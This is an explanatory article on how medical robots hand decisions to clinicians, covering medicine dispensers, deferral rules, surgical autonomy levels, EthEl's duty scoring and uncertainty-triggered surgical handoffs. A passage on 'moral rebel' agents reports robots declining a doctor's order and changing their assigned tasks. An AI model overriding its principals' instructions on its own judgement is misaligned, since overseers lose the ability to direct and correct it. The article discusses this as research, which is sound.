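# Handing a Robot's High-Stakes Decisions to a Clinician: Design, Records and the Evidence on Human Oversight

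## What a handoff is and what can go wrong with it

In medical robotics, a handoff is the transfer of a decision or physical control from a machine to a person. Designers can program machines that work around patients, from home medicine dispensers to surgical robots, to stop and call someone when a decision needs a clinician's judgement or authority. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a handoff is one way to provide it. Whether the person who takes over has real or only nominal control depends on details of design and staffing. Much of the research on handoffs comes from automated cars and diagnostic software, because surgical robots rarely hand anything over yet.

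Medicine dispensers in Finnish homes already hand the decision about a missed dose to a nurse. When a dose is due, the dispenser speaks a reminder, sounds a signal, lights up a button and shows written instructions. Pressing the button releases a sachet with the tablets for that hour. If nobody takes the sachet within a preset time, the dispenser moves it into a locked canister rather than leaving the tablets out or offering them again with the next dose, either of which might harm the patient. A telecare system then alerts the home-care unit, where a nurse can phone the patient or visit to give the dose.

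Rantanen, Parkkari and colleagues (2017), in *An In-home Advanced Robotic System to Manage Elderly Home-care Patients' Medications*, tested this machine, the Evondos E300, in a study that its maker funded. Over 727 days of use in 27 patients' homes, it gave 2,090 reminders. It failed to deliver the sachet 15 times, and 12 times the patient left the sachet where it was, which together make about one call for every 27 days of use. Nurses had picked patients who were committed to their treatment, so a less willing group would probably produce more calls. One Finnish region has about 680 dispensers in use, according to Western Uusimaa Wellbeing Services County's *Automatic medicine dispenser brings freedom and security for those living at home* (2023). At the study's rate, they would produce about 25 calls a day.

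### Five steps

A handoff has five steps: the machine detects that it should not decide alone, it calls a person, it informs that person, the person decides, and someone or something records what happened. Any one of these steps can fail even when the other four work.

Recognition depends on the deferral rule, the rule by which a machine chooses between acting and calling a person. The dispenser follows a crude but clear rule and calls a person if the sachet is still uncollected when the time window ends. But a patient can collect the sachet and throw away the tablets without setting off an alarm. This is a missed call, in which the machine acts alone when it should have called a person. Rantanen and colleagues did not observe patients swallowing the tablets, and assumed that a patient who had collected and emptied a sachet had taken the medicine. In an unnecessary call, the machine calls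 a person when it would have done well alone, for example when the patient is in the bath and would have collected the sachet two minutes later. A longer time window would spare the nurse that call but delay the alarm for a patient who has fallen.

Next, the call has to reach somebody who can act on it. The call fails if the nurse is busy with another patient or too far away. The telecare system guards against this with a chain of emergency contacts and an alarm that stays active until someone has resolved the problem. The important measure is takeover time, the time between a machine's call and the moment the person has effective control. When the dispenser jammed during the study, an investigator on duty brought the medicine within one to two hours. That was soon enough for these patients but would be far too slow in an operating theatre. Ordinary home care, with no investigator standing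 by, may well be slower.

A nurse who answers the call also needs to know what has happened to the patient, but the message "Dose not collected" gives no reason. The patient may have overslept, fallen or decided not to take the drug. Mertz, Tornbjerg and Nøhr (2021), in *User Perception of Automated Dose Dispensed Medicine in Home Care*, distinguish patients who consciously depart from a prescription from those who do so unintentionally, but the nurse would receive the same message in both cases. A camera helps the carer find out the reason. The City of Helsinki's *Video connection to an automatic medicine dispenser introduced* describes a service in which a carer makes a video call to the dispenser at an agreed time and stays on the line while the client takes the medicine. The carer can see the client and ask questions, but only at the agreed times.

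Then the person has to decide, and this step fails when she merely confirms what the machine has proposed. Convenience can make that more likely. The City of Helsinki's *Helsinki's home care services test out a new way of distributing medication* reports on a 2026 pilot with 16 clients in which staff can release an untaken dose remotely, which previously required a visit. During that visit, a nurse might have found out why the dose was still there. The pilot's dispenser has a camera, so she can still get some of that information if she looks for it.

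The record comes last. The Finnish system saved alerts, button presses and whether the patient had removed the sachet. That list doesn't include a nurse's reason for giving a dose late or leaving it out, so a log of this kind can cover everything the machine did without explaining the decision. In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots that work alongside clinicians, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) want documentation to state who started the task, who approved the escalation, who performed the rescue and who remained accountable for the final decision.

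### In the loop and on the loop

Two terms describe the person's role before anything goes wrong. A human is "in the loop" if the machine may not act until a person has decided or approved, and "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) defines the first term somewhat more loosely, but its examples from clinical trials fit both definitions. A researcher who reviews software's selection of candidates for a trial is in the loop. A person is on the loop when software processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and flags the ones it cannot handle.

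One machine can use both arrangements. The dispenser hands out routine doses with a nurse on the loop, but once it has locked a sachet away, nothing more happens to that dose until a person acts, so the nurse is then in the loop. A handoff is often this switch, and it is demanding for someone who had no reason to be paying attention a minute earlier.

At that point she needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. A surgeon who has it notices blood in the field, knows which vessel it comes from and expects the patient's blood pressure to fall.

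Three other terms describe ways a person can be present without being in charge. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has been reliable, so that its failures are noticed late or not at all. For example, a nurse whose dispensers have run smoothly for months stops opening the alert list before lunch. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, as when a physician prescribes the dose on the screen although the kidney results beside it call for half. Rubber-stamping is approving a machine's decisions without examining them, as when a clinician clears forty queued requests in two minutes. Complacency is mainly a hazard on the loop, where the job is to watch, and rubber-stamping is mainly a hazard in the loop, where the job is to approve, so moving a person from one position to the other may replace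 one problem with another. A hospital can test for either with a seeded error, which is a known mistake placed among real or test cases to see whether reviewers catch it.

Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning from Ranisch and colleagues about the "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians and patients become scapegoats for failures that began in a machine whose workings they could not see. A person who has a formal veto but neither the time nor the information to use it is in that position.

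### Uncertain decisions and morally salient ones

Which decisions should a machine pass on in the first place? The obvious answer is the ones it is unsure about, and it is incomplete. A morally salient decision is one that turns on someone's rights, wishes or competing interests, such as a refusal of treatment, and not only on technical facts. It can come with a great deal of technical uncertainty or with none:

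- A competent patient clearly refuses a drug. The machine has the right patient and the right drug, and it has registered the "no" correctly. The decision is certain and morally salient.
- A surgical robot cannot tell which of two folds of tissue to grasp. That is uncertain and morally neutral.
- A confused patient pushes the cup away and mumbles. Perhaps she is refusing, perhaps she has not understood, and it is unclear whether she can make the choice. That is both.
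- A patient presses the button and the eight o'clock sachet comes out. That is neither.

A simple deferral rule would miss the first case. Let *p* be the robot's estimate of the probability that its preferred action is correct, *E* the harm from a wrong action, and *C* the burden of calling a clinician, measured on the same scale. The robot should call when the expected harm of acting exceeds the burden of calling, or (1 − *p*) × *E* > *C*. If *E* is twenty times *C*, it should call whenever *p* is below 0.95. A robot that gives its best grasp a probability of 0.6 will call the surgeon. A robot that puts the probability that it heard a refusal at 0.99 will log the refusal and move on, and no clinician will learn that a patient has just stopped her heart medicine. Raising the threshold to 0.995 would catch this case but would also give the surgeon far too many calls about tissue, because *p*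 is the wrong measure for deciding when to call.

Moral salience can't always be treated as uncertainty about what ought to be done, so a better estimate of *p* would not cover every case. Treating it that way is somewhat plausible for the confused patient. But when the patient clearly refuses, everyone may agree that nobody should force the drug on her, and someone with clinical authority still has to make sure she knows what stopping will do, ask why she wants to stop, and perhaps offer something else. The machine does not gain that authority by judging correctly that she should not be forced.

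Most working systems seem to measure only uncertainty, though the evidence for this is indirect. Wu and colleagues define autonomy partly by a system's ability to "escalate uncertainty", and they list four occasions for slowing down, raising an alert or returning control: confidence falls, sensor data conflict, the patient shows discomfort, or the task moves beyond its predefined boundary. Only discomfort starts with the patient, and a calm person can refuse without showing any. In the same review, they say that consent and preferences help determine whether a technically feasible action is clinically appropriate, but no confidence score contains information about either.

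The Finnish dispenser is an exception. It estimates no probabilities, and it detects some refusals by luck, since a patient who wants none of her tablets may leave the sachet untouched. If she objects to only one of five tablets, she can open the sachet and throw that one away without triggering a call.

### Levels of surgical autonomy

In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a scale, from level 0 to level 5, for how much a medical robot does without a person. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, adapted it to surgery and applied it to the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots. The FDA had first cleared 15 of these before 2015 and later cleared them again with expanded capabilities.

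| Level | Name | Who does what | Robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No autonomy | The surgeon works without robotic equipment | Not counted |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement; the robot filters tremor or limits motion | 42 |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The robot carries out a preprogrammed action that the surgeon selects and sets up | 4 |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans for this patient, the surgeon chooses or revises one, and the robot executes it | 3 |
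| 4 | High-level autonomy | The robot selects the best plan and, once the surgeon approves, executes it with minor changes as needed | 0 |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot plans and operates without the surgeon's approval | 0 |

The three robots at level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Only 19 of the 49 robots had data from clinical testing, including all three at level 3.

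Level 4 is the only level whose definition includes a robot asking for help. If changes during the operation push the robot's uncertainty past the limits for guaranteed safety, it may request the surgeon's intervention, for instance by "temporarily handing over control to the surgeon". The trigger is uncertainty alone, so a robot could fully meet the definition without being able to detect a morally salient decision. Lee and colleagues add that a level 4 robot must be able to complete the procedure even if the surgeon does not intervene, which is hard to reconcile with an uncertainty already beyond safe limits. This leaves unclear whether the surgeon's intervention is optional or necessary for safety. *The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, proposes that each automated function come with a declaration of its uncertainty, handover plan, override rights and accountable supervisor,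 which would at least force a manufacturer to say which applies to its robot.

Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, disagree that the bottom rows of the table should be empty. They put bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4, because the machine and not the hand alters the tissue, and they call the cardiac pacemaker level 5 "in all but name". Lee and colleagues seem right about bone milling by the wording of the scale. Level 4 requires the robot to select the plan and adjust it along the way, but in the description Gumbs and colleagues give, the surgeon validates the plan beforehand and the robot runs it as a programmed sequence. Pacemakers are not surgical robots, so they fall outside the count, but they show that patients already live for years with devices that sense, decide and act with no clinician in the loop.

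The FDA count stops in December 2023, but later sources do not suggest that clinical use has changed much. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that no one has reached the highest level and that AI-assisted surgical robots still serve mainly as aids to clinicians. The dental robots described in *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026) are at levels 1 and 2. Some of them drill the jaw by themselves, with a clinician supervising throughout. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, points out that on the da Vinci system, the dominant robot for soft-tissue surgery, the surgeon still controls the camera and instruments from a console. The robot that has removed gallbladders autonomously has done so only on animal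 tissue in a laboratory.

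## An eldercare robot whose patient refuses medicine

The Finnish dispenser cannot tell whether a patient has refused a dose or slept through it. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, designed a robot that can tell the difference, EthEl (short for "ethical eldercare robot"). They have programmed parts of the design into Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran.

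*Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' 2010 article in Scientific American, describes their first prototype, a Nao robot that could find a patient, bring the medicine, talk to the patient and e-mail an overseer, typically a physician. The overseer first entered when the dose was due, how much harm skipping it could do and how soon, and how much good the drug could do and how soon that benefit would disappear. From these inputs the robot calculated how far each action satisfied or violated three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The scores changed as the hours passed because a late painkiller, for example, matters little at first but more once the pain returns. The robot e-mailed the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

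Philosophers call these prima facie duties, meaning that each one binds unless another outweighs it. The approach goes back to W. D. Ross in 1930. Its defenders hold that people can see which duty should take priority in a particular case, but they give no general rule for resolving conflicts. The Andersons try to derive such a rule from the cases.

### From agreed cases to a rule

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, start with a patient who refuses a drug when skipping it would do some harm. The robot can either notify the overseer or not. Notifying scores +1 on preventing harm and −1 on respecting autonomy, while not notifying scores −1 and +1. Suppose ethicists agree that notifying is right. Subtracting the scores for not notifying from those for notifying gives (+2, −2), which means that notifying is two degrees better on preventing harm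 and two degrees worse on respecting autonomy. Subtracting in the opposite order gives (−2, +2), a negative case that the rule must exclude.

The Andersons' software, GenEth, feeds such cases to inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that looks for a logical rule covering every positive example and no negative one. GenEth begins with a rule so loose that each action counts as preferable to the other. It then gradually raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the rule excludes all the negative cases and still covers all the positive ones.

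A second case, invented here for illustration, shows why the resulting rule has several clauses. A patient refuses a vitamin, skipping it does no harm, and the ethicists want the robot to leave her alone. On preventing harm and respecting autonomy, not notifying scores (0, +1) and notifying scores (0, −1). Let *H* and *A* be how much better one action scores than the other on each. Preferring not to notify gives the positive case (0, +2), and preferring to notify gives the negative case (0, −2). No single pair of minimums for *H* and *A* works, because any pair low enough to accept the positive cases from both examples also accepts (0, −2). The rule therefore needs two clauses, and the first action is preferable if *H* ≥ 1, or if *H* ≥ −1 and *A* ≥ −1.

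The rule that the Andersons actually derived for medication reminders has the same shape, with a third quantity, *B*, for the difference in benefit to the patient. The robot should notify the overseer if any of these holds:

- *H* ≥ 1
- *B* ≥ 3
- *H* ≥ −1, *B* ≥ −3 and *A* ≥ −1

The robot overrides the patient's wish to be left alone if doing so prevents harm or secures a large benefit. For the vitamin, *H* is 0 and *A* is −2. Even if notifying were two degrees better on benefit, none of the rule's conditions would be met, and the robot would not notify anyone.

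An ethicist sometimes gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores. GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist then has to find what distinguishes the cases. That difference becomes either a new duty or a finer scale for an existing one.

### One refusal, scored

In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz describe a later version of the robot that chooses among six actions by weighing seven duties. The robot reduces its sensor data to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "reminded", "refused medication" and "ignored warning". A decision tree, derived from examples that the project's ethicist supplied, converts these into a score for every action on every duty. The rule then ranks the actions. When a dose first falls due, reminding ranks first because it is the only action that honours a commitment.

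*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) gives the scores for the moment after a patient refuses a reminder, when the robot's battery is full and it has not yet warned her. Scores can range from −2 for a serious violation of a duty to +2 for strong satisfaction. The table omits two duties, concerning lack of interaction and long immobility, because every action scores zero on them.

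| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for work | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warn the patient | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek another task | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

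"Warn" means telling the patient that the robot will notify the overseer if she keeps refusing. Of the listed actions, seeking another task comes closest to accepting her refusal.

The rule for this version has ten clauses, each setting minimum differences between two actions. One action beats another if the differences between them meet every minimum in at least one clause. Warning and notifying differ only on autonomy, where warning is one degree better. Warning beats notifying because one clause requires only that an action be at most one degree worse on readiness and at least as good on every other duty. No clause ranks notifying above warning.

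Compared with seeking another task, warning the patient is two degrees better on preventing harm and one better on readiness, but two degrees worse on doing good and one worse on autonomy. Under another clause, an action ranks higher if it is at least one degree better on preventing harm, no more than two degrees worse on doing good, no more than one worse on commitments and no worse on immobility. Warning meets these conditions, though it is as much worse on doing good as the clause allows. The table's rows follow the full ranking, and the robot warns the patient.

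If she does not respond positively, the robot notifies the overseer. Liao and colleagues give no scores for that later step, but a small change would be enough to produce it under their clauses. If an ignored warning lowered the harm score of warning from +1 to 0, notifying would be one degree better on harm, and the same harm clause would rank it first.

### The price of telling someone

The −2 for notifying is the only score of that size in the table. In the 2010 article, the Andersons explain that a robot can violate a patient's autonomy by reminding her too often or notifying the overseer too soon. If the robot only warns the patient, nobody else learns of her refusal. If it notifies the overseer, someone with influence over her care learns something she may have wanted to keep private, and may pressure her. A handoff therefore has a moral downside for the patient even when the overseer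 does nothing wrong. The simple deferral rule should include this downside in *C*, the burden of calling a clinician.

In this case, the −2 penalty only makes the robot give one warning before it notifies the overseer. The harm clause sets the minimum for autonomy at −4, the largest gap the scale allows, so no violation of autonomy can stop an action that prevents more harm. Notifying the overseer therefore still ranks above seeking another task, and if the designers deleted warning from the list, the robot would notify the overseer immediately.

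It also rests on a debatable view of autonomy, because the robot scores notifying at −2 whatever the patient's reason for refusing. Suppose a patient refuses because she wrongly believes she has already taken the tablet. A nurse who corrects her gives her back control over her own treatment, so notifying arguably deserves a positive score. For a patient who refuses after thinking about the drug for weeks and discussing it with her doctor, −2 may be too mild.

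The warning creates a different problem, because a patient who hears that the robot will report her may swallow the tablet to avoid a fuss. The robot then registers a positive response and notifies nobody. If she wanted to stop because of a side effect, the robot should have notified a clinician, but the log shows a success.

### What the robot can recognise

The perception "refused medication" is recorded only as yes or no, and none of the ten perceptions covers the patient's reason, her understanding or the kind of drug. Because the scores in Liao and colleagues' version depend only on these perceptions, refusing a vitamin produces the same table as refusing a heart medicine. The 2010 prototype assumed the patient was a competent adult, but it distinguished better between drugs because the physician entered how harmful a missed dose would be.

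The design does allow the list to grow. GenEth adds duties whenever contradictory verdicts reveal a gap. Liao and colleagues add an eleventh perception, an abnormal battery, and logical rules for contradictory readings. When sensors report a battery as full, low and abnormal at once, the robot rejects "full" and keeps "low". Similar rules might help with a patient who says no while reaching for the cup. But a designer has to think of the case first, and the robot gets no signal when it faces a feature that isn't on the list.

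In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) describe a broader method called moral-scene assessment, which some of them were developing. A camera system identifies objects and people. A knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, then connects the properties of the objects to the vulnerabilities of the people. An object's danger depends on the person, so a loose rug is a hazard for a patient with a walking frame but hardly one for her nurse. The robot has to work out which possible harms it is responsible for, and then either avoid them or hand the decision to a person.

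This would let a robot recognise hazardous combinations that nobody had entered individually. It seems less suited to refusals, because it is designed to detect harm, and a refusal can be morally salient even when no harm will follow. Hutler and colleagues also suggest that a robot may not be responsible for harm that a competent adult chooses to risk, so on their approach the robot could accept a calm refusal of heart medicine without calling anyone.

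They also object that the Andersons' method uses training cases written for human professionals, which may teach a robot principles that suit only humans. A nurse may properly challenge a patient whose decision is not fully autonomous, but people may not want a machine to judge a patient's autonomy. This objection is stronger against the warning than against the call, because in the warning the machine itself puts pressure on the patient.

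### Relying on agreement among ethicists

The method needs cases on which ethicists agree. The Andersons accept this and conclude that machines should not make decisions where no such agreement exists. They think this still leaves many decisions that machines could make. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) argue in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* that people agree more readily about how machines should treat them than about how people should treat each other. The paper also reports running the design in both a simulated and a real robot.

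Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, tested the rules on five ethicists. Each answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four fields: medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the software's in 123 of 140 instances, or 88%, and a majority never disagreed with it on any question. These results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time, and about 60% of the questions were cases from which GenEth had learned its rules. The other four ethicists agreed in 95 of 112 instances, or 85%.

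The ethicists disagreed most about reconsidering treatment, where a health worker must either try again to change a patient's mind or accept her decision. The Andersons say that a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive field, and that the ethicists agreed more clearly about medication reminders. That's fair, but a patient who responds to a reminder by refusing her medicine presents the same choice. The views of five ethicists also can't represent those of patients or nurses.

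The Andersons' ban on contested decisions applies when designers choose what a robot may do, but no similar rule applies while the robot is running. If the robot ranks two actions equally, it may pick either. Some ties are harmless, such as one between charging and looking for work. But a tie between notifying a nurse and accepting a refusal suggests that the agreed cases do not settle the matter, and the designers could have made the robot call a clinician when this happens. The robot would then defer when it is morally uncertain, as a surgical robot might call its surgeon when it is technically uncertain.

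### After the call

The Andersons illustrate the complete EthEl with a scenario in an assisted-living facility. A resident in the middle of a conversation tells the robot that he will take his medicine later, and it accepts the delay. It returns later because his doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the drug. He ignores the robot. It explains the problem, but he still does not agree to take the medicine, so it finds a nurse, tells her this and returns to its charger.

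The design doesn't cover the nurse's decision. The robot can explain why it called her, since each of its choices traces back to a clause and each clause to the cases behind it, but she should be told more than that. She still has to find out why the resident refused and decide what to do about it, and nothing in the design stops her from just telling him to take the medicine.

*Interaction Design Patterns for Social Robot Assistance of Moral Decisions in Healthcare*, a Delft thesis, focuses on the professional. Its robot leaves a resuscitation decision to the clinician and confronts her with the dilemma so that she reflects on it systematically. One version uses speech alone and another combines several channels, and the robot protests and displays distress. The evaluation compared both with a neutral scenario and tested whether people perceived the confrontation as intended, which doesn't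 show whether it improved decisions. A clinician might reflect more when a machine protests, or she might do whatever makes it stop, which would be close to automation bias. A robot that set out the considerations on each side without acting upset would reduce that risk.

### Rules with exceptions

Newer work on care robots gives less weight to learning from ethicists and more to rules that people can read. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, want health workers, carers and patients to settle moral conflicts in advance, so that the robot only executes their choice. Each rule has the form "when A then B unless C". For a patient who refuses medicine, the rules come to this:

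- If the medicine is critical and urgent, such as an asthma inhaler, the robot administers it and calls support within one minute.
- If it is critical but less urgent, such as an antibiotic, the robot has two hours.
- If it is not critical, the robot leaves the patient alone and counts the refusal.
- After ten refusals, the robot calls support and resets the counter.

Unlike the Andersons' later table, these rules treat insulin and vitamins differently. A nurse can also easily inspect and dispute what triggers a call. For example, if the robot calls only after ten refusals in a row, a nurse can see that nobody will hear about a refused daily vitamin for ten days.

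The rule for critical medicine is more troubling because the robot gives the drug and calls support in a single action, so the person who answers the call may not be in the loop. Criticality and urgency also don't show whether the patient is competent, and a competent adult may refuse insulin. The less urgent rule was published in two versions that differ. The robot waits two hours before giving the drug in the English version but must act within two hours in the coded one, which would allow it to act at once, so a clinician who approved the English version would have approved a different rule from the one the robot runs.

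Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that people using their method may still miss some exceptions. Their robot is hypothetical, and they leave interviews with health workers for future work. The Andersons' evidence consists of a prototype, a scenario and a questionnaire for ethicists. None of this shows how many calls a nurse would receive on an ordinary shift, how often a robot would mishear a refusal, or whether patients would be better off. There are data from real homes for the Finnish dispensers, but they were not designed to flag moral decisions.

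### When the clinician orders force

All these designs treat the overseer as the safeguard, but sometimes the overseer is the one who wants to override the patient. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, studied how people judge that situation. They first interviewed 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, in nine Finnish homes for the elderly, and found that autonomy and trust were central to the residents' worries about care robots. Then, in four experiments, a total of 2,150 participants read a short story in which a doctor orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. The nurse was either a human or an advanced robot, and either followed the order or respected the patient's refusal.

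People approved more of nurses, human or robot, who respected the refusal. They also found forced medication more acceptable from a human nurse than from a robot. Three of the experiments varied the scenario to test these findings. The findings held whether the nurse was described as competent or incompetent, whether the patient lived or died afterwards of an unrelated cause, and whether or not the supervision above the nurse was fully automated.

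These reactions to stories don't settle what a robot should do on a ward, but they raise doubts about the rule under which a robot gives critical medicine to a patient who has refused it. They also suggest that a doctor's order does not make force by a machine as acceptable as force by a person. Laakasuo and colleagues cite earlier work by Vanderelst and Willems in which approval depended on how ill the patient was and on what the robot did, from repeating a request to giving the drug by force. A graded autonomy score can represent differences in what the robot does, but none of the ten perceptions covers how ill the patient is.

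If a robot should sometimes disobey, its planning software must allow it to. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes five simulated rescue agents that can change their task list while carrying it out. A user orders each agent to rescue a particular victim before a deadline, on a map with hazardous areas and other people in need. One agent just follows the order. A utilitarian agent picks up extra victims whenever doing so raises its score, which gives 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each one on board, with deductions for deaths, hazards and time. A deontic agent, which follows norms regardless of the outcome, avoids hazardous areas when it can. A fourth agent combines the utilitarian and deontic approaches, and a fifth, the "dutiful" agent, also refuses any detour that would make it miss the assigned victim's deadline.

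In the worked example, the utilitarian and combined agents both stop for a second victim and reach the first too late. The dutiful agent goes to its assigned victim first, then rescues another. Across the experiments, the dutiful agent completed its assigned task at a high rate while keeping the benefits of extra rescues and of following norms. For a care robot, "never medicate by force" could be such a norm, and the robot could continue its round after declining the order.

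But none of the mechanisms that distinguish the five agents involves calling a person. A rescue vehicle that takes a safer road may not need to call anyone. If a care robot declined to medicate a patient and told no one, she would go without the drug while her doctor believed she had received it. The robot would have to tell someone, preferably someone other than the doctor who gave the order.

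## A surgical robot that calls the surgeon when it is uncertain

Surgical robots usually need help for a more technical reason than care robots do. An anaesthetised patient cannot refuse anything, but her tissue may be stiffer than any the robot has handled, or shaped differently. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that predicts when it is likely to fail and asks a person to take over. The robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. In each trial it had to pull a piece of chicken or beef into a given shape, much as an assistant holds tissue out of the surgeon's way.

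### Five networks and their disagreement

A depth camera captures the surface of the tissue as a cloud of points. A neural network called DeformerNet calculates the next movement from this cloud, a second cloud showing the desired shape, and the point where the gripper holds the tissue. The robot moves, the camera captures the surface again, and the process repeats until the calculated movements are tiny. DeformerNet trained on 11,566 simulated manipulations of a soft box and never on real tissue.

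A single network gives a movement without indicating how far to trust it. Thompson and colleagues therefore trained five copies on the same data, each from different random starting weights. Such a group is an ensemble. On familiar tissue the five should propose nearly the same movement, while on unfamiliar tissue they have less reason to agree. The robot carries out the average proposal and measures the disagreement. If *x*₁ to *x*₅ are the proposed changes in the gripper's position and *x̄* is their average, the disagreement is

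*V* = (|*x*₁ − *x̄*|² + … + |*x*₅ − *x̄*|²) / 5

A similar measure for rotation uses the angles between each network's proposal and the average.

The size of *V* was a poor guide to when the robot should call the surgeon. In 30 trials on chicken, *V* took much the same values whether the robot went on to succeed or fail. The change in *V* from the first prediction to the next was far more informative, because disagreement fell more sharply in the trials that succeeded. Thompson and colleagues compared successes and failures using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. For position, the divergence was 0.36 with *V* and 3.11 with the change in *V*; for rotation, it was 0.51 and 4.08.

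They report this as an empirical finding, but it has a plausible explanation. Raw disagreement probably depends on things besides whether something has gone wrong, such as how far the tissue has to move. If the first pull works, the tissue is closer to its goal, so the remaining movements are smaller and the networks disagree less. If the robot has gripped the tissue in a bad place, the tissue doesn't respond as it should and the disagreement persists.

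The robot calls for help if its positional disagreement falls by less than 0.310 after the first movement. The corresponding threshold for rotation is 0.487. After a call, the surgeon completes the task by remote control. Thompson and colleagues chose both thresholds from the 30 trials to balance missed calls against unnecessary ones. The warning comes early, but the robot has to pull on the tissue once before it can call.

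### Forty trials

The robot then performed 20 new trials on chicken and 20 on beef. Without help, it would have failed in 21 of the 40, or 52.5%. With the position threshold, it failed in 2, or 5%.

| Threshold | Justified calls | Missed calls | Unnecessary calls | Successes without a call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | 19 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| Rotation | 19 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Both (call if either is crossed) | 20 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

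Thompson and colleagues say that the position threshold still allowed autonomous work in about 78.9% of trials, but that figure is 15 of the 19 trials in which the robot needed no help. Across all 40 trials, the robot succeeded alone in 15 (37.5%) and called a person in 23. Failures did fall, but a person did the work in every trial that a call kept from failing.

The thresholds set on chicken carried over to beef without adjustment, and the position threshold was right in 18 of 20 trials there. Results were less even on a task with two arms, one of them under human control. In ten trials, the position threshold produced seven calls when only one was necessary, while the rotation threshold produced only that one. The position threshold had been the better of the two with one arm, so a hospital would have to test each new task to learn which threshold works better for it.

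### The cost of an unnecessary call

Why not simply make the robot more cautious? Thompson and colleagues answer with an objective that counts both kinds of error. The best rule minimises

missed calls + *d* × unnecessary calls

where *d* is the chance that a needless call causes a failure somewhere else, for instance because the surgeon was supervising another robot. The position threshold scores 2 + 4*d* and the combined threshold scores 1 + 9*d*. The two are equal at *d* = 0.2, so the combined threshold wins only if fewer than one needless call in five causes a failure elsewhere. The rotation threshold, at 2 + 8*d*, never beats the position threshold.

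Thompson and colleagues don't estimate *d*. It must be close to zero for a surgeon who sits at the console with nothing else to do, and 0.2 seems high even for a busy one. On this arithmetic, the more cautious rule looks right.

But the share of calls that are needed depends on how often the robot would fail, and in these trials it failed about half the time. That rate mostly reflects how many hard cases the researchers included, since the same networks succeeded in all 20 trials on familiar, well-gripped tissue and in only 1 of 15 on deliberately difficult cases. If the robot would instead fail in 10 of 1,000 tasks, and the position threshold kept the same error rates, the robot would catch 9 of the 10 failures and make about 208 unnecessary calls, so only one call in 24 would be needed.

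Hospitals have had this problem with software that warns prescribers about unsafe drugs. Nanji and colleagues (2018), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, found that clinicians at one teaching hospital overrode about 73% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across the alert types studied, about 60% of overrides were appropriate, including nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug warnings but few overrides of warnings about a patient's kidney function. Irrelevant warnings can lead people to dismiss relevant ones too, which is usually called alert fatigue. A fixed *d* omits this effect because it counts only harm elsewhere and is the same for the two-hundredth needless call as for the first. The greater danger may be that the surgeon starts to ignore justified calls.

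Tests in simulation can also make unnecessary calls look rarer than they are. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes a robot that steers a wire through blood vessels. In simulation, its failure predictors caught at least 99.3% of failures. On a physical bench model, the predicted risk rose before failures but also during successful runs, when it often exceeded the 50% level that triggers a visual warning. According to the paper, such a detector could add to the operator's workload or lead her to withdraw the wire unnecessarily.

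### When the surgeon may fail too

Thompson and colleagues' objective has no term for justified calls, which amounts to assuming that they all end well. A good outcome was nearly guaranteed in their experiment, because the researchers had already made each goal shape themselves by steering the robot by hand. They then reset the tissue and had the robot try to reproduce the shape.

In an operation, the robot would call the surgeon about the hardest cases, and she would fail in some of them. If she failed in 10% of the 19 justified calls, that would add 1.9 expected failures to the 2 missed calls, making 3.9 in 40. This is still far fewer than 21, but almost twice the reported number. She might also fail in some of the unnecessary calls, where the robot would have succeeded. If she failed in 10% of those too, the total would be 4.3.

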